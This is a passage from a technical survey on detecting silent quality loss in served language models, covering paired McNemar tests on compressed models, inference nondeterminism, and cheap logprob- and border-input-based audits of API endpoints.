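Data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, suggest, however, that an agent's failure rate falls over the course of a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need. Doubling the length of a task with a 50% success rate would then reduce success to 25%. Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis showed the decline. With the estimated rate of decline, the same doubling reduces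 success to about 35%. But Ord had noted earlier that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if the failure rate were constant within each task.

These studies measured models' ordinary mistakes, and serving faults may accumulate differently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It describes long runs that tend either to go well or to derail completely.

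The assumption of a constant recovery rate is also doubtful. According to *LEAD* (2026), a single step that a model consistently gets wrong can make success on a long task practically impossible, even with a majority vote over several attempts. A serving fault that corrupted the same step every time could have this effect even if the model recovered well at other steps. The formula is useful for a rough estimate, but a company that wants to know how a fault affects 20,000-token tasks has to run tasks of about that length.

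### Measures that can move when the score does not

Recovering from an error takes extra work, which may lengthen the response. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step into the reasoning of nine models, eight wrote 9% to 32% more than in their original reasoning. Part of this increase came from the interruption itself, since inserting a correct step also lengthened the reasoning of most models, by up to 14% among these eight. The ninth model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much whether the inserted step was right or wrong.

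Length is a noisy measure because healthy responses vary widely in length. Suppose the standard deviation of length equals its mean, and a fault that affects 16% of requests makes those responses 10% longer. The average length then rises by 1.6%, which takes about 48,000 tasks per run to detect. If the model never recovers and the fault lowers the pass rate on affected requests by 30 points, the pass rate is the better measure, because it needs only 1,300 tasks per run. But if recovery cuts that drop to 1.5 points, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.24 points, which takes 515,000 tasks per run to detect.

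A length test should also look for both increases and decreases. Paraphrasing the reasoning shortened it in seven of the nine models and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Harmless changes, such as an instruction to be brief, can also alter length, so an alarm needs a follow-up test of quality.

For agents, a tester can also count retries and failed tool calls (unsuccessful requests to outside programs). Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, and failed calls occur in 5% of healthy tasks and in every affected task. Detecting the fault then takes about 10,000 tasks per run, as in the earlier example of an error with a 5% background rate. If the fault adds a failed call to only half of the affected tasks that would otherwise have had none, detection takes about 40,000 tasks per run. The tester should count tasks with a failure rather than individual calls, because Khanal and colleagues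 note that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so one task can contain several failed calls.

Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disordered over five consecutive calls. Meltdowns were most frequent in the strongest models, occurring in up to 19% of runs, because those models tried more ambitious strategies. The meltdown rate could therefore rise as a model improves.

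Each additional measure adds another chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks the score, length, retries and tool errors separately at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the four are independent, a healthy model sets off at least one alarm 19% of the time. Lowering the rate to 1.25% for each measure keeps the total at about 5%, but each test then needs about 54% more tasks to keep the same power.

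## How much does comparing the same items on both versions help?

Most of the sample sizes so far are for independent runs of the baseline and the deployed model. Comparing the two task by task removes much of the noise, because two versions of one model usually pass and fail the same tasks. In good conditions, this reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a 0.24-point drop from 515,000 to about 14,000.

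### Why only the flips matter

Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts by sorting the items into four groups. These are the counts for the Llama 3.1 8B model and the version that lost 0.79 points, which stores its intermediate results in an 8-bit cache:

| | Baseline failed | Baseline passed |
|---|---|---|
| **8-bit cache failed** | 13,512 | 1,241 |
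| **8-bit cache passed** | 1,042 | 9,487 |

The two versions score the same on 22,999 items, so these items cancel in the difference between the overall scores. The drop comes entirely from the 2,283 flips, of which 1,241 were for the worse.

If the new version is as good as the baseline, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give at least 1,241 heads in 2,283 tosses, which is about 1 in 59,000. If the two runs had been independent, a drop of 0.79 points would have had a p-value of about 4%, just below the usual 5% limit.

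Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is exact because it uses the binomial distribution, which gives the true probabilities for coin tosses, instead of approximating them with a bell curve. It therefore remains valid when very few items flip. If only five flip, all five must get worse to raise an alarm, which would happen about 3% of the time if each were equally likely to get better or worse.

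### How many items a paired test needs

Let each item count as 1 if it got worse, −1 if it got better and 0 if it stayed the same. The average over all N items is the measured drop. For a healthy model, the true average is zero and the variance equals the flip rate, p_flip, so the standard error is √(p_flip / N). The test raises an alarm when the drop exceeds t_α standard errors, where t_α is the same number as z_α in the earlier formula. If the true drop is δ, then

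**power = 1 − Φ(t_α − √(N / p_flip) × δ),**

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Solving for N gives

**N ≈ (z_α + z_power)² × p_flip / δ².**

This is the formula for independent runs with p_flip in place of 2p(1 − p). That term is also a flip rate, since two independent runs with a pass rate of 60% disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, of the items. The further p_flip falls below 2p(1 − p), the more pairing helps.

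Detecting the fault with a perturbation rate of 0.8% takes about 14,000 items if 1.3% of them flip, and about 215,000 if 20% flip. These flip rates must include the flips the fault itself causes, which are at least 0.24% of items. If noise alone flips 1.3%, the total is 1.54% and detection takes about 16,500 items. The table adds the fault's own flips to several noise levels that Kübler and colleagues measured on the 8B model.

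| Difference between two healthy runs | Flips from noise | Items needed at ρ = 0.8% | Items needed at ρ = 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same setup at temperature 0) | 1.3% | 16,500 | 160 |
| Other serving software or chips | 2.8% | 33,000 | 200 |
| Original against an 8-bit copy with no measurable loss | 8.7% | 96,000 | 360 |
| Random sampling at temperature 0.3 | about 20% | 217,000 | 670 |
| Unrelated runs | 48% | 515,000 | 1,300 |

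The smallest item counts are slightly too low because the formula uses a normal approximation. With 160 items and about ten flips, the exact test has about 74% power, and it needs roughly 180 items to reach 80%.

A company that serves an 8-bit copy of a model should therefore compare it with an earlier run of the same 8-bit copy. Using the 16-bit original as the baseline takes almost six times as many items to find the rarer fault. The company still needs to compare the copy with the original once, when it introduces the copy, because comparing two 8-bit runs cannot show how much compression degraded the model.

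If a model's answers vary from run to run, a company can run each item several times on each version. It should then compare the item's average scores, because counting repeats as separate items would understate the noise, as in the LeetCode study.

Kübler and colleagues handle this with a permutation test. For each item, they swap the two versions' average scores at random, and they repeat this up to 100,000 times to see how often chance produces a drop as large as the observed one. They tried it on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 24 attempts at each question in two benchmarks. Cutting the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once, from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered the score by 7 points, and the test detected the drop. An 8-bit cache lowered the score by only 0.16 points, which could easily have been chance.

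### What the experiments found

The main experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They covered six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total, or 20,282 for the 70B model, whose maths results were unusable. Kübler and colleagues flagged a version if any of three tests gave a p-value below 5%. The p-values given here come from the pooled test, which treats all the benchmarks as one.

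| Version | Score drop (points) | Flips | p-value | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same setup run again | −0.02 | 1.3% | 63% | No |
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point copy | −0.04 | 8.7% | 60% | No |
| 8B, 8-bit weights only | 0.11 | 4.5% | 21% | By the two other tests |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.002% | By all three |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | Near zero | By all three |
| 70B, 8-bit floating-point copy | 0.20 | 3.2% | 6.3% | No |
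| 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 2.5% | By two of three |
| 70B, 8-bit integer copy | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.001% | By all three |
| Mistral, 8-bit floating-point copy | 0.09 | 6.8% | 31% | No |

The result for the 70B model's 8-bit cache shows how much pairing can help. The drop of 0.29 points had a p-value of 2.5% with pairing, but would have had one of about 28% with independent runs. Kübler and colleagues conclude that their tests can confidently attribute drops of 0.3 points to real degradation, but this result doesn't support that much confidence. They tested 17 versions, and each had up to a 15% chance of a false alarm because any of three tests could raise one. One or two false alarms would not be surprising, and this result could be one of them.

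The versions that passed may still have degraded slightly. At a flip rate of 8.7%, a test with 25,282 items has 80% power only for drops of about 0.46 points or more. Nearly two thirds of such tests would miss a 0.24-point drop. If noise flips only 1.3% of items, a test with the same items would detect that drop about 92% of the time.

The researchers also found what looks like a real serving fault. A 4-bit copy of the 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller in a spot check with other software, so they suspect a bug in vLLM, the serving program they had used.

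The rerun flipped 1.3% of items overall, but the rate varied widely between benchmarks. MATH, a set of 5,000 hard maths problems, had 328 of the 331 flips, which is 6.6% of its items. Four of the other five benchmarks had none. Tasks that require more writing seem to have more noise. The 8-bit cache flipped 7.2% of items in the standard version of MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style benchmark, but 15.5% in a version where the model generates its answer as text. A fault has more chances to do damage in a long answer, as the previous section showed, but harmless rounding differences also have more chances to change the result. At MATH's noise level, finding the 0.8% fault would take about 73,000 problems.

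### Combining several benchmarks

A fault may damage one kind of task and leave the rest alone, so the best way to combine benchmarks depends on the damage. The three tests of Kübler and colleagues suit different patterns:

- The **pooled test** adds up the flips from all benchmarks and runs McNemar's test once. It works best when the damage is spread evenly. A large benchmark that the fault doesn't affect adds noise and weakens it.
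- The **largest-drop test** measures how far each benchmark's flips depart from an even split, in standard errors, and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for every benchmark to see how often chance produces a maximum that large. It works best when the damage is confined to one benchmark.
- **Fisher's method** calculates a p-value for each benchmark and adds up their logarithms, so several moderately suspicious results can together raise an alarm. In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, its power lay between those of the other two tests under both patterns.

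A fault that misroutes requests at random would lower scores on all benchmarks, so the pooled test is well suited to detecting it. If the fault affected only very long requests, and most of those were in one benchmark, the largest-drop test would be better.

The tests disagreed about the 8B model with 8-bit weights. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 17 answers got worse and only 4 got better. This imbalance led the largest-drop test and Fisher's method to raise an alarm, with p-values of about 1.4% and 1.3%. The pooled test missed it because it combined more than 1,100 flips from all six benchmarks. The drop may be real damage to one skill or a false alarm, and a company could find out by testing the model on new questions of the same kind.

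### Why identical computations give different answers

The noise in a paired test at temperature 0 begins with the rounding differences mentioned earlier. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model also rounds as it adds up long lists of numbers, though it keeps more digits, so the order of addition slightly changes its results.

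The order changes mainly because of batching, according to Thinking Machines. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software may add the numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. Repeating a calculation on the same batch gives identical results, but batch size depends on how busy the service is, so to any one user the result appears to vary at random.

A tiny difference changes the model's choice of token only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 19 open models in 16-bit arithmetic. The two leading tokens were exactly tied at between 0.15% and 6.2% of steps, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.2%. Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared responses generated alone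 with those generated in changing batches. The responses usually matched for hundreds of tokens at first, but rarely converged again after the first difference.

Thinking Machines sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference would not affect a score, but a similar one in the middle of a proof might.

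Reasoning models are more exposed because their outputs are longer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, which is fewer than three of the contest's 30 problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, it was zero on AIME and about 0.1 points on the larger set.

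Restarting a server can also change answers. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) gave 2,400 multiple-choice decisions to two models built for such tasks. Restarting the serving program vLLM with identical settings changed none of the smaller model's decisions at 16 bits, but it changed 20 (0.8%) in a 4-bit format. Another program, llama.cpp, handled one request at a time and gave identical results after a restart. A company therefore has to measure the noise on its own system by comparing healthy runs that differ in the same ways as the runs it plans to compare.

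### What deterministic inference would buy

In September 2025, Thinking Machines published software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 responses to the Feynman question were identical. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach.

If healthy runs always match exactly, any difference is evidence of a fault. About 200 responses then give an 80% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as in the Thai character example, provided the fault changes at least one token in each affected response. The paired test needs about 16,500 items to catch the same fault, even with little noise. But a difference alone doesn't show that the answers got worse.

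Determinism slows the service down. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 42 to 55 seconds with the deterministic versions. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the server's output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

The alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and then rechecks them in groups of fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of requests need no correction, and the checks slow only the requests that require determinism. A company could require determinism for its test requests and still serve everyone else at nearly full speed.

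Exact comparison also requires the baseline and the deployed model to use the same software and the same type of chip. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for checking that a provider runs the model it claims to, notes that real services often mix several types of GPU and custom software. An upgrade to faster software would change some outputs even if it did no harm, so a company would need the paired test to judge the upgrade. If a company tests in deterministic mode but serves users with the faster code, the tests can miss a bug in the faster code.

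### Removing items that never flip

Items on which both versions always agree cost money to run but add nothing to McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. They tried this on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with the model generating its answers. They ran the healthy 8B model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and found 5,604 questions that it got right every time or wrong every time.

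| Compressed version | Flips on all 12,032 items | Flips on the 6,807 kept items | Flips lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 (20.5%) | 2,116 (31.1%) | 14% |
| 8-bit cache | 1,864 (15.5%) | 1,662 (24.4%) | 11% |

The published figures don't quite add up, since removing 5,604 questions should leave 6,428. Either way, the smaller set needs little more than half as many attempts and keeps most of the flips. But the ten preparatory runs took about 120,000 attempts, and each later test of a new version saves only about 5,200, so trimming reduces the total number of attempts only after about 23 tests.

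The method assumes that a fault affects the same items as random sampling does. This is reasonable for compression, which mostly changes answers the model was already unsure of. But a routing fault or a corrupted output can also ruin easy answers, and a trimmed set can miss some of this damage because it leaves out the easiest items.

Items that a healthy model always passes may be the best ones for finding a fault that breaks a small share of requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes half of the affected answers fail, 0.4% of these items flip, all for the worse, and McNemar's test needs about 1,700 items to find the fault with 80% power. With ordinary items and 1.3% noise, it needs 16,500. A company can keep a set of uncertain items to detect damage from compression and a set of easy ones to detect breakage. It should choose the easy items from separate runs, because if it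 picked those the baseline passed in the run under comparison, some would be lucky passes, and the new version would look worse than it is.

### Do flips alone show that a model has degraded?

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed judging compressed models by flips. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi models in six ways and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of items flipped. They argued that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, so a test should measure how much its behaviour has changed as well as its score.

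They also explained why gains and losses nearly balance, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. On MMLU, another exam-style benchmark, the 70B Llama model's top option led the runner-up by an average of 76 percentage points when the model was right and 43 when it was wrong. Compression therefore changed wrong answers at least twice as often as correct ones in most cases, and somewhat more than a third of those changes were to the right option.

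Dutta and colleagues' evidence that flips indicate real harm comes mainly from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of 10. The 70B model scored 7.43, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But all six comparisons use the same baseline score, so if that score was high by chance, it could have produced all six drops. One 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 after compression, although compression had changed 9% of its correct MMLU answers and 17% of its wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, but the same noise could explain part of the losses. They also read the 70B model's responses and found more mistakes after compression, but acknowledged that this reading was subjective.

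Kübler and colleagues object that the 2% limit for a negligible loss is arbitrary, and that flips occur even when nothing has changed. In their results, a rule that treats 5% flips as degradation would wrongly flag the 8-bit floating-point copy of the 8B model, which had 8.7% flips and no measurable loss. It would also wrongly pass the 8-bit integer copy of the 70B model, which had 4.2% flips and lost 0.61 points.

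In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) separate the number of flips from their direction. They tested 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model. Among the 17 mildest, a measure of how far the token probabilities had moved correlated strongly with the number of flips (0.94) but not with the benchmark score (0.00). The lack of correlation with the score is partly due to how they selected the mild group, because they set its boundary where that correlation stopped being significant. This selection doesn't explain the strong correlation with the number of flips. The same pattern was weaker in a second group of 16 mild versions of a coding model, with correlations of 0.55 for flips and −0.24 for the score.

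Flips can still matter to users when the score stays the same. In a larger test by Blagojevich and Sunderland, a 4-bit version of their 27-billion-parameter model lost a net six questions out of 31,275, because 436 answers got worse and 430 got better. A business that acts on each answer would see hundreds of changed decisions. The study also partly answers the objection that flips occur anyway. Restarts, batching and other harmless differences never changed more than 0.92% of decisions in the 2,400-item test, whereas 4-bit compression changed 3.5% to 5.8%.

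The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as degradation. If it means a lower success rate, only an excess of losses over gains is evidence of it, and extra flips in both directions make that excess harder to detect. But if a routine restart normally flips 1% of items and one day flips 5%, something has changed, and the company has a reason to run a larger test of quality even if the score has not moved.

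## Can tests of the output distribution find changes that a benchmark score misses?

A benchmark score depends only on whether each answer passes. Two versions of a model can word every answer differently and still pass exactly the same tasks, in which case even an item-by-item comparison would show no answer changing between pass and fail. A more sensitive test compares the versions' output distributions, which are the probabilities each version gives to all possible responses to a prompt. The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same distribution, so any difference counts as a change, even if it doesn't affect the score.

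Nobody can measure the whole distribution. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10²⁵⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens. Each method therefore compares a feature of the distribution that it can estimate from a small sample.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, wanted to know whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models serve the weights that Meta published. Their main test has four steps:

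1. Take 25 short passages from Wikipedia and ask the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten continuations per passage from the baseline and ten from the service under test, each up to 50 tokens long, at a temperature of 1.
3. For every pair of continuations of the same passage, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Check whether two continuations from the same source match more often than two from different sources.

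The distance between the sources is the average match within the first, plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between them. Suppose two continuations from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources serve the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The tester repeats the calculation many times with two samples from the baseline to find out how large a distance chance can produce.

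Statisticians call the measure of similarity in step 3 a kernel, and the choice of kernel determines what the test can find. If the kernel depended only on whether each response passed a task, the test would compare pass rates and miss any change that did not affect them. A kernel that counts only identical responses can in principle find any difference, but a small sample may not contain two identical responses. Counting matching positions is a compromise between the two.

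With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark slightly biases the choice of tokens so that the provider can later recognise its own text.) It also had more than 50% power to detect 42 steps of fine-tuning (further training on new examples), even when the new examples were code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. A change to the weights seems to affect a model's output on unrelated subjects too, so a tester doesn't need to guess which subject to ask about.

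Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 as different from the published weights.

### Comparing probabilities instead of text

Sampled text is an inefficient way to measure probabilities. Suppose a change lowers the probability of one possible first token from 60% to 59%. By the sample-size formula for two independent runs, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 30,000 from each version to detect the drop. But some services also return log probabilities (logprobs), and this token's logprob falls from −0.511 to −0.528 in every response. If rounding differences make the reported value fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.01, about five responses from each version are enough.

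*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* turns this into a test that needs one token of input and one token of output:

1. Send the letter "x" ten times to each version and ask for a single token, along with the logprobs of the most likely candidates. Services that offer logprobs return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. If a candidate is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
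3. Average each token's logprob over the ten responses from each version.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and repeat steps 3 and 4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Averaging is necessary because the same request can return slightly different logprobs each time, for the reasons given in the previous section. Prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about 1% better than the single letter, so the content of the prompt hardly matters. Access to logprobs is a bigger limitation. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 returned them.

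### How small a change each test can find

The same study introduced TinyChange, a benchmark for measuring how sensitive such tests are. It makes 58 altered copies of a model, in series where the size of the change doubles from one copy to the next. Some copies are fine-tuned on real conversations for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have 0.1% to 100% of their weights removed (pruning) or random noise added to every weight. The researchers made copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each copy with its original 1,000 times, and each original with itself 1,000 times.

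They scored each test by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of real changes that a test detects against its false-alarm rate, at every alarm threshold. The AUC equals the probability that comparing an altered copy with the original gives a larger test result than comparing the original with itself. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

A test with an AUC of 0.9 can have much less than 90% power. If the test results follow bell curves of equal width with and without a change, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to about 57% power at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 80% power requires an AUC of about 0.96.

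| Test | Material | Overall AUC | Smallest pruning found (AUC of 0.9) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | One token after the prompt "x" | 0.915 | 0.1% of weights, the smallest tested | $0.14 |
| Small MMLU test | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 6.25% of weights | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 50% of weights | $146 |

The yearly costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each test uses ten responses per prompt, so collecting a new sample takes ten hours. Cost can end a monitoring project. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

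The 95% intervals for the overall AUCs of the first two tests overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the AUCs don't clearly show which test is better. Each AUC also averages over very different changes, from a single training step to the removal of every weight. The tests differ more clearly on small changes, where logprob tracking could detect the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the MMLU test could detect removal only at about one in 16. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

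All three tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. After one step on the smallest model, LoRA had changed the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

The MMLU test in this comparison is more sensitive to change than a benchmark score would be, because it averages how far the accuracy on each question has moved in either direction. In an overall score, gains on some questions would cancel losses on others, as they did in the compression experiments. The comparison therefore probably understates how many small changes an ordinary score misses.

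Model Equality Testing did much worse here than one might expect from its 77.4% power in the original study, though the two figures measure different things. Many of the changes in TinyChange are also much smaller than the compression and watermarking that Gao and colleagues tested.

### Monitoring commercial services

The low cost allowed the researchers to track logprobs on the 189 commercial endpoints mentioned earlier. They collected more than 1.7 million responses and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from 7 providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

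The monitoring of live endpoints used a much stricter rule than the laboratory tests. It compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the next, and flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The average logprob also had to move by more than 1.0, which means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule keeps noisy endpoints from setting off constant alarms, but it would miss most of the subtle changes the method can detect under controlled conditions.

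No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked four of them about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 cases are still strong evidence that outputs changed, but without confirmation from providers, they can't show what proportion of real changes the method found.

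### Inputs on which two tokens are nearly tied

Most services return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the response. Chauvin explains in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that almost any change to the model is likely to break this near-tie and noticeably change which tokens the model outputs.

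A low temperature magnifies the effect. A model gives every token a raw score, and the software divides these scores by the temperature T before converting them to probabilities. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, and the first leads by a gap g, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

The table shows what happens when a small change to the model moves the gap by 0.02.

| Temperature | Probability of the first token, starting from a tie | Probability of the first token, starting from a lead of 1 |
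|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 73.1% → 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55.0% | 99.995% → 99.994% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88.1% | practically 100% → practically 100% |

If the most likely tokens are tied before the change, a tester needs more than 120,000 samples from each version to detect it at a temperature of 1, but only about 20 at a temperature of 0.01. A low temperature hides the change completely if one token starts with a clear lead, because both versions then produce that token every time.

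The general result compares signal with noise. If the gap moves by a small amount d, the probability p moves by about p(1 − p) × d / T. The standard deviation of a single draw is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second gives

**signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √(p(1 − p)) × d / T.**

In a tie, p is one half, so the ratio is d / (2T), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. With a clear favourite, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as T falls, which outweighs the division by T, so the ratio goes to zero. The paper proves the same result for any number of tokens and for almost every direction in which the weights can change. The exceptions are changes that leave the tie intact, for example by raising the scores of all tied tokens equally.

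Exact ties occur because computers store the scores with limited precision. Rounding noise makes paired tests harder, but at a temperature of exactly 0 it also lets a tester find ties just by repeating a request. On a service with fully deterministic inference, repetition would reveal no ties.

B3IT works as follows:

1. Send many very short inputs, three times each, at temperature 0. Keep those that do not always give the same first token. An evenly tied input passes this check 75% of the time.
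2. Send five of these inputs 50 times each to record how often each token comes out.
3. At every later check, send the five inputs three times each and compare the proportions with the recorded ones.

The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two samples. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the samples have no token in common. If an input changes from an even split between two tokens to always giving one of them, the distance is 0.5. However, three draws from an unchanged even split all give the same token a quarter of the time, so a single input would be unreliable. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about 0.1%.

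On a larger version of TinyChange, with nine models and even smaller changes, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Logprob tracking did slightly better overall, so it remains the better choice where a service returns logprobs.

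The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They could not use the method on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after a confirmed change.

In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public announcement by the provider Together AI confirms one of these changes, stating that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model would go to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Two more may be related to a similar announcement about a DeepSeek model. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

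### A change is not necessarily a loss of quality

None of these tests measures whether the answers got better or worse, because logprob tracking adds up absolute differences and the other two methods use distances, which have no direction. Very sensitive tests also find changes too small to matter. For example, logprob tracking can detect one step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation, which is unlikely to make a model noticeably worse.

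Gao and colleagues tested how closely their distance follows quality on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Across pairs of endpoints and model versions, the distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had similar accuracy but very different text. In one pair, both versions of Llama 3.1 8B almost always failed, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Most users would not consider these equally bad even though the pass rates are similar, so part of the mismatch comes from the limits of pass rate as a measure of quality.

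Monitoring of real services has also found changes with no sign of harm. In one case from the logprob study, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means the provider had altered how it converts tokens to text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, found by a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the responses with an earlier set. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to another company's hardware after a machine failed.

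How quickly a monitor raises an alarm does not indicate how harmful the change is, either. In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a switch to different serving software in the first round after the change, although such a switch need not affect quality. It took 18 rounds to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Changed settings can also affect these tests. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test resellers of AI models by asking the model to choose from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. An audit uses five such questions and 250 requests, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It detected most substitutions among 16 recent models. But for some models, even a minor change to the settings could make the audit report a substitution when the model was the same. That may be a false alarm for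 someone checking which model is running, but it may be a real warning for someone checking whether quality fell, since one added line in a system prompt made Claude Code worse.

These tests can also miss a harmful change if it doesn't affect the feature they measure. Logprob tracking and B3IT measure only the first token of a response to a very short prompt, so they would miss a change that made the model stop too early, or a fault that affected only long documents. Logprob tracking also records the probabilities before the software picks a token, so it could miss a bug in the picking itself, such as one that occasionally inserts a Thai character.

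The logprob tracking paper proposes the method as a first check that prompts a more thorough investigation. Its field results suggest that this is affordable. At 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, a company would run the expensive quality test about once a year for each endpoint, on top of any tests already planned. A year without alarms would not show that quality had held up, because the strict alarm rule ignores small changes and some faults never affect the first token.

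### Small samples and rare faults

TinyChange alters the model itself, so the perturbation rate is 100% and ten requests give ten observations of the change. If a routing fault affects 0.8% of requests, the chance that ten requests include at least one affected request is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 8%. That chance rises to about 83% if the fault affects 16% of requests.

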